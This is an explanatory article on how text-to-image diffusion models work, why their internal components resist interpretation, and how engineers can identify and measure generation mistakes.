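# Why text-to-image diffusion models are hard to interpret, and what that means for correcting their mistakes

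## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what an interpretable component is

A text-to-image diffusion model is a computer program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise a little at a time, guided by the prompt. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. In *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to non-equilibrium thermodynamics and date its rapid spread to the years since 2020. Diffusion models now also produce speech, forecasts and plans for robots.

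When a text-to-image diffusion model produces a wrong picture, whoever has to correct the model finds that no part of its network is labelled. Engineers trained the network to remove noise and did not assign any internal part a specific job, such as setting the colour of a scarf.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training uses real pictures with captions. To the computer a picture is a long list of numbers, written $x_0$. The *forward process* spoils this picture over $T$ steps. Each step shrinks the numbers slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve:

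$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t$$

The designers fix $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. It sets how much noise step $t$ adds.

Many steps collapse into one. Write $\alpha_t$ for $1-\beta_t$. After two steps the original picture carries the factor $\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2}$, and the variance of the accumulated noise is $\alpha_2(1-\alpha_1) + (1-\alpha_2)$, which simplifies to $1-\alpha_1\alpha_2$. The pattern continues, so with $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$,

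$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the result is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise, and a person could still make out the subject. At 0.01, the picture is multiplied by 0.1 and the noise by about 0.995, so the result looks like static.

This shortcut makes training simple. The program picks a picture, a random step $t$ and a fresh draw of noise, mixes them with the formula, and passes the mixture to a neural network, the *denoiser* $\epsilon_\theta$, which has to predict the noise. Training then nudges the weights $\theta$ so as to reduce the average squared error:

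$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,c)\,\big\|^2$$

Here $c$ is the caption in numerical form. The loss has no term for scarves, colours or any other nameable concept. A denoiser that predicts noise well presumably has to use such concepts in some way, since it is easier to separate noise from a scarf if something in the network responds to scarves. But the loss is the same for any two internal arrangements that predict the noise equally well, whether or not a person could follow them.

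Generation runs the other way. There is no picture to begin with, so the program draws $x_T$ as pure noise and applies the *reverse step* again and again:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t\,\eta$$

The bracket subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise. The factor in front undoes the shrinking, and the last term adds a small amount of fresh noise $\eta$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. A number called the *seed* fixes the random draws, so repeating a prompt with the same seed and settings reproduces the picture, while changing the seed gives a different one.

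Lakhani and colleagues report that diffusion models usually take tens to many hundreds of steps to generate an image, though some newer methods need far fewer. The same network, with the same weights, runs at every step and takes the previous step's output as its input, so an early error can affect all the later steps.

Many newer models use a close relative of diffusion called *flow matching*. Its common form uses a straight line from picture to noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ now running from 0 to 1, and trains the network to predict the direction along that line, $v = \epsilon - x_0$. Since $\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v$, the predicted direction also gives the predicted noise. Finding the source of a mistake is much the same problem in these models, because they also run a single network repeatedly and train it with an objective that doesn't refer to named concepts.

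### One prompt from words to picture

A user might give the prompt "a white bunny in a red scarf" to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old version that researchers still use in experiments.

The *text encoder* acts first. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, so the vectors carry information related to images, which the denoiser needs (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023, *Diffusion Explainer*). Version 1.5 uses 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, with padding for short prompts. CLIP's encoder mixes each token with the ones before it, so the vector at "scarf" reflects "white" and "bunny" as well as "red".

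The denoiser works in a smaller *compressed image space* instead of on pixels, so $x_t$ in the formulas is a compressed picture. Two networks, trained separately from the denoiser, translate between this space and pixels. An encoder compresses pictures for training, and a *decoder* converts the finished result to pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the compressed picture is a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each position, 16,384 in all. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many.

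Researchers often call this compressed space the "latent space", but they also use the term for other things. Lakhani and colleagues found it used for the sequence of noisy pictures, the compressed pictures, and the activations, which are the numbers that the denoiser's layers compute. A claim that redness "lives in the latent space" is therefore unclear without knowing which of these its author meant.

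In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the denoiser is a *U-Net*. Its first half reduces the grid to fewer positions with more numbers at each, and its second half restores the original size. *Skip connections* carry fine detail directly from the first half to the second. The middle of the network, called the bottleneck, holds the most compressed and abstract version of the picture, so researchers often study it.

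The prompt enters through *cross-attention*. At each position $i$ on the grid the network computes a query $q_i$, and from each text vector $j$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It compares the query with all the keys and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

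where $d$ is the length of the query. Suppose a position near the bunny's neck gives 0.6 of its weight to "scarf" and 0.2 to "red". Most of what it receives from the text then comes from those two tokens. If positions on the bunny's back also give a large weight to "red", the fur may come out red. There is no single place to check for this, however, because the U-Net has many cross-attention layers, each layer has several heads that compute their own weights, and all of them run again at every step. The network also uses *self-attention*, the same operation with keys and values taken from the other grid positions, which keeps distant parts of the picture consistent.

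Newer models often replace the U-Net with a *diffusion transformer*, which cuts the compressed picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and passes the sequence through a stack of similar layers without the U-Net's hourglass shape. Stable Diffusion made this change in its third version, which also replaced cross-attention with *joint attention*, where text tokens and picture patches form one sequence and every token attends to every other. The attention formula stays the same, but the sum now runs over both kinds of token. This matters for tracing faults because cross-attention leaves the text vectors fixed while the picture changes, whereas joint attention updates both. Halfway through the stack, the vector that began as "red" also contains information from the other words and from the picture.

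Left to this machinery alone, pictures tend to follow the prompt loosely. *Guidance* strengthens its effect. At each step the program runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one (written $\varnothing$), and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The number $w$ is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and at 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction with the prompt. In Lee and colleagues' interactive guide, users can compare scales of 0, 1, 7 and 20 and see the picture follow the prompt more closely as the scale rises. At 7, if one entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value is 0.9, far above both predictions. An oddity in the picture may therefore come from exaggerating the difference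 between the two predictions and not from either prediction itself.

After the last step, the decoder turns the compressed picture of the bunny into pixels. It is hard to predict how much a single word will affect the image. Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for a cute bunny, one of which also contained the phrase "pixar character". The phrase made the bunny more cartoonish and its colours more vivid but didn't change its pose. Other small edits change nearly everything. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) present an open-source toolkit for studying these models in *DreamReader*, and call the mechanisms behind such sensitivity "poorly understood". They attribute part of the difficulty to the models' design, since researchers can intervene on the text encoder, denoiser, decoder or guidance, and on the denoiser at every step.

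### The product around the model, and which products use diffusion

Most people use a text-to-image model only through a product, in which other programs process the prompt before the model receives it and the image before the user sees it.

One such program is a *prompt rewriter*, usually a language model that expands or alters what the user typed. The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a thinking mode that reworks a basic prompt before drawing. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reports that the model first researches the prompt and plans the composition, and can search the web. If the scarf comes out blue, the rewriter may have dropped the word "red".

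Filters are the other addition. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the sequence of checks in a later version. A language model first checks the request against policy and refuses some requests. A separate monitoring model then checks all text and images sent to the generator, followed by the finished picture, and can stop the process at either point.

OpenAI's staff wrote prompts to provoke forbidden pictures and used them to test the Sunburst model together with its safeguards. Of these prompts, 77.0% led to an acceptable picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. For sexual content, 10.4% led to an acceptable picture, 89.1% were blocked, and 0.52% produced a forbidden picture that was not blocked. These figures measure the whole product, so they reveal little about what the generator would have drawn without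 the safeguards. A developer could improve them without changing the generator's weights.

Outsiders can tell whether a product's image generator is a diffusion model only from what its maker publishes. Stable Diffusion's published design shows that it is one. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, states in *FLUX 3* (2026), its July announcement of the current generation, that all the model's capabilities rest on one "multimodal flow matching model". In October, the company introduced a smaller model in the family, with downloadable weights and 5.6 billion parameters, in *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). The newest model, announced on 3 December in *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), is probably also a flow model, though a shared family name is weaker evidence than a description of the design.

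OpenAI discloses less about how its image generators work, although it reports in *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. Its system card for version 2.5 names no architecture, and The Next Web reports that the company declined to say whether version 2.0 uses diffusion, an autoregressive method or a hybrid. (An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones, as language models do with text.) OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the company's March 2025 generator as a new approach compared with DALL·E 3, "embedded natively" in the language model GPT-4o. That description doesn't rule out a diffusion stage at the end. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) shows several possible designs for GPT-4o's image decoder and labels them speculation.

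Google's documents also leave unclear how its image models produce pixels. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the models as built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose model. The architecture entry in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) likewise describes the image model as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card.

For some of the most heavily used image generators of late 2026, nobody outside the companies can say with confidence that the models use diffusion, let alone measure their activations. Research on the internals of image generators relies on models with public weights, mostly older ones. Lakhani and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025, kept 81 studies out of 1,489 records, and found that the vast majority of the models studied used a U-Net. Findings from those studies may not apply to diffusion transformers.

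### Components with names, and explanations after training

A *feature* is a property that a network represents internally, such as redness or the presence of a scarf. Researchers usually picture it as a direction in the activations, which are the numbers a layer computes. If $h$ is the vector of a layer's activations and $r$ is the direction for red, the dot product $r\cdot h$ measures how much red is present. Individual entries of $h$ need not mean anything on their own.

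An *intrinsically interpretable component* is a part of a model that designers constrain during training so that its values stand for concepts people can name. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model produced by analysing it after training. Lakhani and colleagues, who note that the field lacks rigid definitions, draw a different distinction. They reserve "interpretability" for insight into a model's internal mechanisms and "explainability" for after-the-fact analyses that clarify outputs without requiring transparency. The distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc depends on whether a component's meaning was set during training or found afterwards. A researcher who analyses a finished denoiser and finds a direction for red has gained real insight into its mechanism, but the account is still post-hoc because nothing in training tied that direction to red.

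Designers can reserve a unit for "red" in one layer of the denoiser. They collect training pictures labeled for whether red is present, add a penalty to the loss whenever the unit disagrees with the label, and route information through the unit so that later layers depend on it. (A layer made up entirely of such units is a concept bottleneck.) When a picture comes out with unwanted red, an engineer can read the unit's value, set it to zero and run the model again. The unit gives the engineer an obvious place to start, but they still have to test whether later layers get all their information about red from it.

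The second version is an ordinary layer with perhaps a thousand numbers per position, shaped only by the noise-prediction loss. It may well contain a direction for red, but nobody chose that direction or recorded where it is. To find it, the engineer has to gather examples with and without red, compare their activations and estimate a direction, then test whether moving the activations along it changes the colour and what else it changes.

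Prakash and colleagues tried to make SDXL-Turbo, a fast model related to Stable Diffusion, add glasses to whoever appears in the picture. They wrote about a thousand prompts in pairs, with and without glasses, and trained a small add-on to alter the activations of the U-Net's cross-attention layers. There are 24 of these layers in the first half of the U-Net, 10 in the middle and 36 in the second half. The change worked best in the second half for the prompt "photo of Jack Sparrow", but succeeded in the first half for "photo of Simba". Some other prompts were difficult to change. This was a demonstration on a handful of prompts rather than a systematic survey, but it shows that the layers where a change works may differ from one prompt to the next.

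Named units only help with distinctions that somebody thought of beforehand. If the model draws the bunny red and its scarf white, a single unit for "red" could have the same value as it would for the correct picture, because both pictures contain red. To expose the error, the designers would have needed units for "red scarf" and "red fur", or a separate unit for each region of the picture.

A diffusion model can also be made more transparent without naming its internal units. Lakhani and colleagues describe Cold Diffusion, a variant that replaces random noise with deterministic damage such as blurring or masking. The generation process is easier to follow because a person can tell what each step is undoing, but the layers inside the network are no easier to interpret.

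### When a picture counts as a mistake

A picture is a mistake only relative to some standard, and the most obvious standard is the prompt. A blue scarf is a mistake if the user asked for a red one. The model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, so if the user asked only for a bunny, a bunny on grass and a bunny on snow are both correct. A picture that matches the prompt is correct by this standard even if it is dull or ugly.

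When the user wants a picture of the real world, the image can also be judged against the facts. A map with a border in the wrong place is wrong even if the prompt never mentioned the border. Some of these errors occur because the model's information is out of date. The Next Web reports that Images 2.0 has a knowledge cutoff of December 2025, so without a web search it cannot accurately show later products or events. A departure from the facts is not an error if the prompt asks for it, as in a request for a medieval knight with a telephone.

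Another standard is the developer's stated policy, which may forbid a picture that follows the prompt perfectly. OpenAI used this standard in its tests. It counted a harmless picture as a success when the prompt was written to provoke a forbidden one, although the person who typed such a prompt would complain that the model had ignored it. The same picture can pass by one standard and fail by another, so an engineer has to decide which standard applies before correcting a model.

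## Why no part of the model can be read as a list of features

The denoiser contains nothing like a list of features in which an engineer could find and correct the one that made a picture wrong. Its layers compute long vectors, and training doesn't ensure that any single number in them represents something a person could name. Part of the argument for this is algebraic, and the rest depends on how real networks turn out, which only experiments can settle.

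### The same predictions from different numbers

The loss depends only on the predicted noise, so two networks that make the same predictions get the same loss even if their internal numbers differ, and such pairs are easy to build.

Suppose a layer computes just two numbers at each position, and that the first happens to measure redness and the second the presence of a scarf. At the bunny's neck the activation is $h=(2,1)$. The next layer has weights $w=(1,3)$ and computes $1\times2+3\times1=5$. Now rotate both vectors by about 53 degrees:

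$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad Rh=(0.4,\;2.2),\qquad Rw=(-1.8,\;2.6)$$

The next layer's result is $-1.8\times0.4+2.6\times2.2=5$, the same as before. The results match for every activation, because $(Rw)^\top(Rh)=w^\top R^\top R\,h=w^\top h$. The rotation doesn't require an extra step when the model runs. If the earlier layer computes $h=Ax$, the second network has $RA$ where the first has $A$.

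The second network is much harder to read. Removing the red from the scarf changes the original activation from $(2,1)$ to $(0,1)$, so only the first entry changes. The rotated activation goes from $(0.4,2.2)$ to $(-0.8,0.6)$, so both entries change even though only the colour did. The next layer's result still falls from 5 to 3 in both networks. Nearly every rotation mixes the concepts in this way, so the loss alone gives no reason to expect the readable version.

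Redness is still there, but it now lies along the direction $(0.6,0.8)$. The dot product of that direction with $(0.4,2.2)$ is 2, the original value, so an engineer who knew the direction could still read the colour.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same argument for word vectors, using an arbitrary linear transformation instead of a rotation. They also explain that the argument fails when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, as many layers do. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves the original $(0,1)$ unchanged but turns the rotated $(-0.8,0.6)$ into $(0,0.6)$, so the next layer computes 1.56 instead of 3 and the rotated network is no longer equivalent. Because the function acts on individual entries, it encourages features to line up with them but doesn't guarantee that they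 will. Elhage and colleagues include the neurons of convolutional networks among these cases. A U-Net consists largely of convolutions, so the rotation argument applies less strongly to it than to the main stream of activations in a transformer.

Some normalisation layers also restrict the choice of coordinates, because they subtract the average of a group of entries and divide by their spread. Such a layer turns $(2,1)$ into $(1,-1)$. If $(2,1)$ is first rotated to $(0.4,2.2)$, the layer gives $(-1,1)$, and rotating that back gives $(0.2,1.4)$ instead of $(1,-1)$. Normalisation that only divides by a vector's length still allows rotation, since rotation preserves length.

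A cross-attention layer compares queries with keys through the dot product $q\cdot k$, which stays the same if all the queries and keys are rotated together. Stable Diffusion 1.5 applies nothing nonlinear to a query or key before that comparison, so the individual entries of these vectors are arbitrary.

### More concepts than dimensions

A layer can have only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has entries, so a layer with a thousand entries has room for a thousand. A model that can draw most of what people ask for probably needs more concepts than that, so finding the right rotation probably wouldn't be enough to separate them all.

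Networks can fit in more concepts by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement known as *superposition*. Three concepts fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for instance red at $(1,0)$, scarf at $(-0.5,0.87)$ and bunny at $(-0.5,-0.87)$. To read a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of its direction with the activation:

| Concepts present | Activation | Red | Scarf | Bunny |
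|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red, scarf | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Red, scarf, bunny | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is present, the readings for the other two are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero. When two are present, their readings are each at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, so a picture of a bunny in a red scarf produces the same activation as an empty picture.

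The arrangement is therefore useful only if few concepts are present at once, a condition usually called *sparsity*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a second condition, that the network can tolerate some interference. It infers that rare features are well suited to superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference. Interference is milder in real layers than in two dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

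Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition without anyone designing it. They trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

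Superposition makes a model harder to repair in two ways. A single entry responds to several unrelated concepts, so its value is ambiguous, and removing one concept disturbs others. In the second row of the table, deleting everything along the red direction leaves $(0,0.87)$. This raises the scarf reading from 0.5 to 0.75, although the edit was meant to change only colour.

It is less certain how much of this happens in image generators. Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks on synthetic data and wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions the more basic assumption that each feature is a single direction. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to recover the separate directions from the mixture, also depend on that assumption.

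### What training without labels can guarantee

A better training method might separate the concepts, but Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone. Many researchers have pursued this separation, called *disentanglement*, in which a change in one factor behind the picture, such as the scarf's colour, should change only one entry of the representation.

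Their argument starts with factors that vary independently, such as scarf colour and the tilt of the bunny's head, written $z=(z_1,z_2)$, and a generator that turns each $z$ into a picture. They prove that there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$ for which every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$, yet $f(z)$ has exactly the same probability distribution as $z$. A second generator can then take $\hat z=f(z)$ as its input, undo $f$ and run the first generator, so both produce the same pictures equally often. A method that uses only pictures cannot distinguish the two generators, so if its representation separates the factors of one, it must mix up those of the other.

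When the factors follow independent standard bell curves, the earlier rotation already does this, because their joint distribution is round and stays the same when rotated. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as factors spread evenly over a square.

Separating the factors may still be possible in practice, because real pictures have structure that a method with suitable built-in assumptions might exploit. Locatello and colleagues proved that such assumptions are necessary, about both the model and the data. Their proof covers only factors that vary independently, although they expect a similar result for others.

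They backed up the theorem with an experiment on variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a few numbers (here ten) and rebuild it. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six training methods, each with six settings and 50 random seeds. How well a model separated features seemed to depend more on the seed and settings than on the method, and without labels they could not tell which models did this well.

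The theorem is at most suggestive evidence about text-to-image models. It concerns a generator's input variables, while an engineer wants to read its intermediate activations. Captions also provide some supervision, although they don't specify which unit should respond to "red". By the theorem's strict standard, the rotated activation above would count as entangled, even though a dot product recovers the redness exactly.

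*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo et al., 2024) cites the theorem for a slightly different claim, that a disentangled representation need not be interpretable to humans. That claim is plausible, since a model could separate factors that nobody has a word for, but Locatello and colleagues didn't prove it.

### Reading a concept is different from finding its use

Researchers often look for a concept by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the concept from a layer's activations. If a probe can distinguish red scarves from blue ones, the layer contains information about the colour, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to draw the scarf red.

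A probe's accuracy does not indicate that the model's output relies on the feature, as Ismail and colleagues note, citing work by Lovering and Pavlick. The two-number layer shows why. If we change the next layer's weights from $(1,3)$ to $(0,3)$ and leave everything else as it was, a probe still reads redness perfectly from the first entry. But the next layer no longer uses that entry, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

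This could realistically happen in a U-Net. The bottleneck may contain the scarf's colour while the second half of the network gets the colour through the skip connections. A probe at the bottleneck would then detect the colour, but editing it there might have very little effect on the image.

Probes can also learn the wrong concept. If most of the red pictures in the training set contain scarves, a probe that detects scarves will score well as a detector of red.

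Testing a supposed colour direction requires changing the activation along it and generating the picture again. A successful edit shows only that the direction *can* change the colour, because a large enough change along it may redden the fur even if the direction contributed nothing to the original mistake.

### One network, run many times

The denoiser runs many times to produce a single picture. The U-Net that Prakash and colleagues tried to steer towards glasses has 70 cross-attention layers. Over 50 steps, with guidance running the network twice per step, a network of that size would perform 7,000 cross-attention computations, each spread over many positions and heads. Prakash and colleagues consider the range of possible interventions much larger than in language models.

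Many of these places will show signs of a mistake without having caused it. Suppose the bunny's fur starts to turn red at the fifth step. Every later run of the denoiser then receives a picture with reddish fur, and a good denoiser tends to keep what is already there. By the thirtieth step, its activations may contain a strong signal for red fur that merely reflects the input. Suppressing that signal may come too late to fix the picture, and even if it works, the engineer won't have learned where the error began.

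The meaning of an activation can also change from one denoising step to the next. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, describes the denoiser as having a separate internal space at each step, because the activations change every time the network runs. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) treats the step and the seed as further influences on the bottleneck, which have to be kept small before the prompt's effect is visible. A single reading from one image is therefore weak evidence about what a word in the prompt does.

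Lakhani and colleagues reviewed studies that found some order in the denoising steps. Choi and coauthors found that denoising proceeds from coarse features to fine ones, and Qu and coauthors found that meaningful associations between text and image emerge only at certain middle and late steps. Findings like these narrow down which steps to search, but not to a single step.

### Directions that emerge anyway

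Even so, trained denoisers do contain structure that people can use. The best-known demonstration is by Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. They worked with trained models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits. Without changing the weights, they could make a face smile by adding the right vector $\Delta h$ to the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck.

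Getting this to work required a change to the reverse step. In a version of the process without fresh noise, each step first estimates the finished picture and then puts back a smaller amount of the predicted noise. The prediction appears in both parts. Kwon and colleagues use the altered prediction $\tilde\epsilon$ only in the estimate and keep the original $\epsilon$ for the rest:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\tilde\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

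Otherwise the change nearly cancels. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ and $\beta_t=0.001$, raising the prediction by 1 in both places lowers the first term by 0.7075 and raises the second by 0.7068, for a net change of less than a thousandth. (Small changes in a consistent direction can still add up over many steps. Guidance alters both places and plainly has an effect.)

The vector for a smile came from a small network trained on 1,000 images, which took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. The training used CLIP to check that the picture changed in the same way as the text when "face" becomes "smiling face". A vector optimised on one face also made other faces smile. Doubling or halving it changed the strength of the smile, and reversing it had the opposite effect, although training had never included that direction. Vectors for different attributes could be added together. Even one fixed vector,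 averaged over 20 images and all the edited steps, gave similar results, which suggests that the many internal spaces are more alike than one would expect from their number.

Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare the bottleneck edits with edits made by DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole model for each attribute. Participants preferred the bottleneck edits in 94.92% of comparisons for ordinary changes to faces and in 63.13% for changes that took the face outside the training data, such as turning it into a Pixar character. Because the method changes the bottleneck instead of only reading from it, it shows that the bottleneck influences the picture.

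The demonstration has clear limits for fixing a text-to-image model. The edits mostly affected the main object and seldom changed the overall style or peripheral objects, which may well include a scarf. Kwon and colleagues left latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion to later work and warned that the bottleneck's meaning might differ there. Some of that work is encouraging. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) finds that a latent diffusion model's bottleneck activations form separate clusters for different artists' styles at all four noise levels it examines.

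A direction may also change attributes other than the one it is named for. If most people with glasses in the training pictures are old, a direction that adds glasses may also add wrinkles. Separating attributes can take deliberate effort, and Lakhani and colleagues list work by Park and coauthors that optimises directions to do this.

It isn't fully clear why the bottleneck should be a good place to look. *CASL* (2026) uses it for both sparse autoencoders and editing, partly because skip connections do not feed into it directly. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) proves that the U-Net's shrinking layers damp independent random noise. That would make signals at the bottleneck steadier, but it doesn't show that meaning is concentrated there.

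These results show that denoisers contain some readable features. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a particular concept has one, that the feature is free of other concepts, or that the model relies on it. An engineer may find a clean direction for the scarf's colour, but has to search for it and test it.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is narrow, as the selection of studies for Lakhani and colleagues' review shows. They used a script to remove 208 duplicates from 1,489 records, then screened the remaining 1,281 by title, abstract and keywords. They read 176 papers in full, kept 64, and added 17 found through citations and hand searches. Of these 81 studies, 35 mainly analyse latent spaces, 16 trace outputs back to training data or prompts, and 14 study how the image develops during denoising.

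The review's chart of model types has 99 entries, presumably because some studies tested more than one model. Stable Diffusion's U-Nets account for 35 and diffusion transformers for 4. The search results depended heavily on wording. In the IEEE database, searching for words beginning with "interpretab" gave 339 results, while "interpret" gave 2,472. The review may well have missed relevant papers, but they are unlikely to reverse such a lopsided count.

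Transformers don't have a U-Net's bottleneck, so an engineer working on one cannot start there. Schaerf tested each layer of several models in turn by generating two pictures in parallel and copying that layer's activations from the first picture into the second at every step. In almost every model, some layers mainly determined the picture's structure, others its content, and others its colours and surface details. The same division appeared in two transformers, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

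However, the location of these layers varied widely between models. The most important ones were late in the first half of the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4, in and just after the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the second half of the U-Net in Kandinsky. An engineer who has found the layers that control colour in one model may therefore have to search again in another.

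## Establishing what the mistake is and which stage made it

Before searching the network for the cause of a bad picture, an engineer has to identify the mistake and the stage of the system that made it. If a user asks for a red scarf and gets a blue one, the prompt rewriter may have dropped the word "red", or the denoiser may have failed to apply it. The engineer can't tell which from the picture alone, and changing the denoiser won't stop the rewriter from dropping the word.

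### The main kinds of mistake

The simplest mistake is a missing object, as when the user asks for a bunny and a dog and gets only a bunny. Sometimes the requested objects merge instead. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) shows Stable Diffusion turning "a lion and an elephant" into one creature with features of both.

The model can also apply an attribute to the wrong object, such as by making the fur red and the scarf white. It can draw the wrong number of objects (four bunnies instead of three) or put them in the wrong positions, although researchers have begun to trace the circuits that handle spatial relations.

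Negation causes trouble because a prompt has to name the thing it excludes. In "a bunny without a scarf", the token "scarf" still supplies a key and a value to every cross-attention layer, so the picture may well contain a scarf. Something similar can happen when the user describes an absence in other words. In the BBC's *AI couldn't picture a woman like me*, Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer, asked ChatGPT for a headshot and specified that her left arm was missing from below the elbow. She kept getting a woman with two arms, or with a metal device in place of a prosthesis. When she asked why, the chatbot replied that it lacked data. That may be true, but the chatbot has no access to what happened inside the image generator, so its explanation is a guess. A new attempt had succeeded by October.

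Stereotypes are harder to identify because a single picture can't show one. Snow in a picture of a Finnish street is fine, and becomes a mistake only when nearly every picture of Finland has it, including those of offices and elections. Efforts to counter stereotypes can also produce factual errors, as happened in 2024 when Google's Gemini generated historical figures with the wrong ethnicity.

Facts can also go out of date. In Germany, 50% of dairy farms gave cows access to pasture in 2012, and that share was projected to fall to 5% in 2025, so the typical farm scene in older training pictures may no longer be typical.

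Early models often made the simple mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 400 prompts, each naming two of 17 animals. Only 12.25% of the pictures showed both animals as separate creatures. Another 20.25% contained a mixture of the two, and in 67.5% at least one animal was missing. The model dates from 2022, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current one fails.

Models may ignore words in a prompt partly because of their training data. When OpenAI introduced DALL·E 3 in 2023, Aditya Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the cause was noisy and inaccurate captions in the training sets. Training on more descriptive, machine-written captions did make models follow prompts better. A test on a finished model can locate the stage where a word gets lost, but it can't show whether better captions would have prevented the loss.

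### One picture proves little

A complaint usually includes one bad picture, and users who got good pictures don't write in. The bad picture shows that the mistake can happen. To learn how often it happens, the engineer has to run the same prompt with many seeds.

Suppose the scarf is missing in 30 pictures out of 100. The observed failure rate is $\hat p=0.3$ with $n=100$, and a standard 95% interval for the true rate (Wilson's) is

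$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

If 30 of 100 pictures show the mistake, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 22% to 40%. With 3 failures in 10 pictures, the interval is 11% to 60%, and with 300 in 1,000 it is still 27% to 33%. A few correct pictures are weak evidence too. A model that omits the scarf 30% of the time will still draw it correctly in all five pictures in about 17% of sets of five ($0.7^5\approx0.17$).

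A result of 0% or 100% also leaves some doubt about the true rate. In *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) generated 100 pictures per prompt. They gave 95% intervals for most results but not for those of 0% or 100%, reasoning that no statistical uncertainty remained. But 100 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as low as 96%.

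These intervals apply to only one prompt. Changing "bunny" to "rabbit" might change the failure rate, and running more seeds with the old wording won't show whether it does. Chen and colleagues spread their 400 pictures over 400 prompts, which shows better how the model handles pairs of animals in general but very little about any particular pair.

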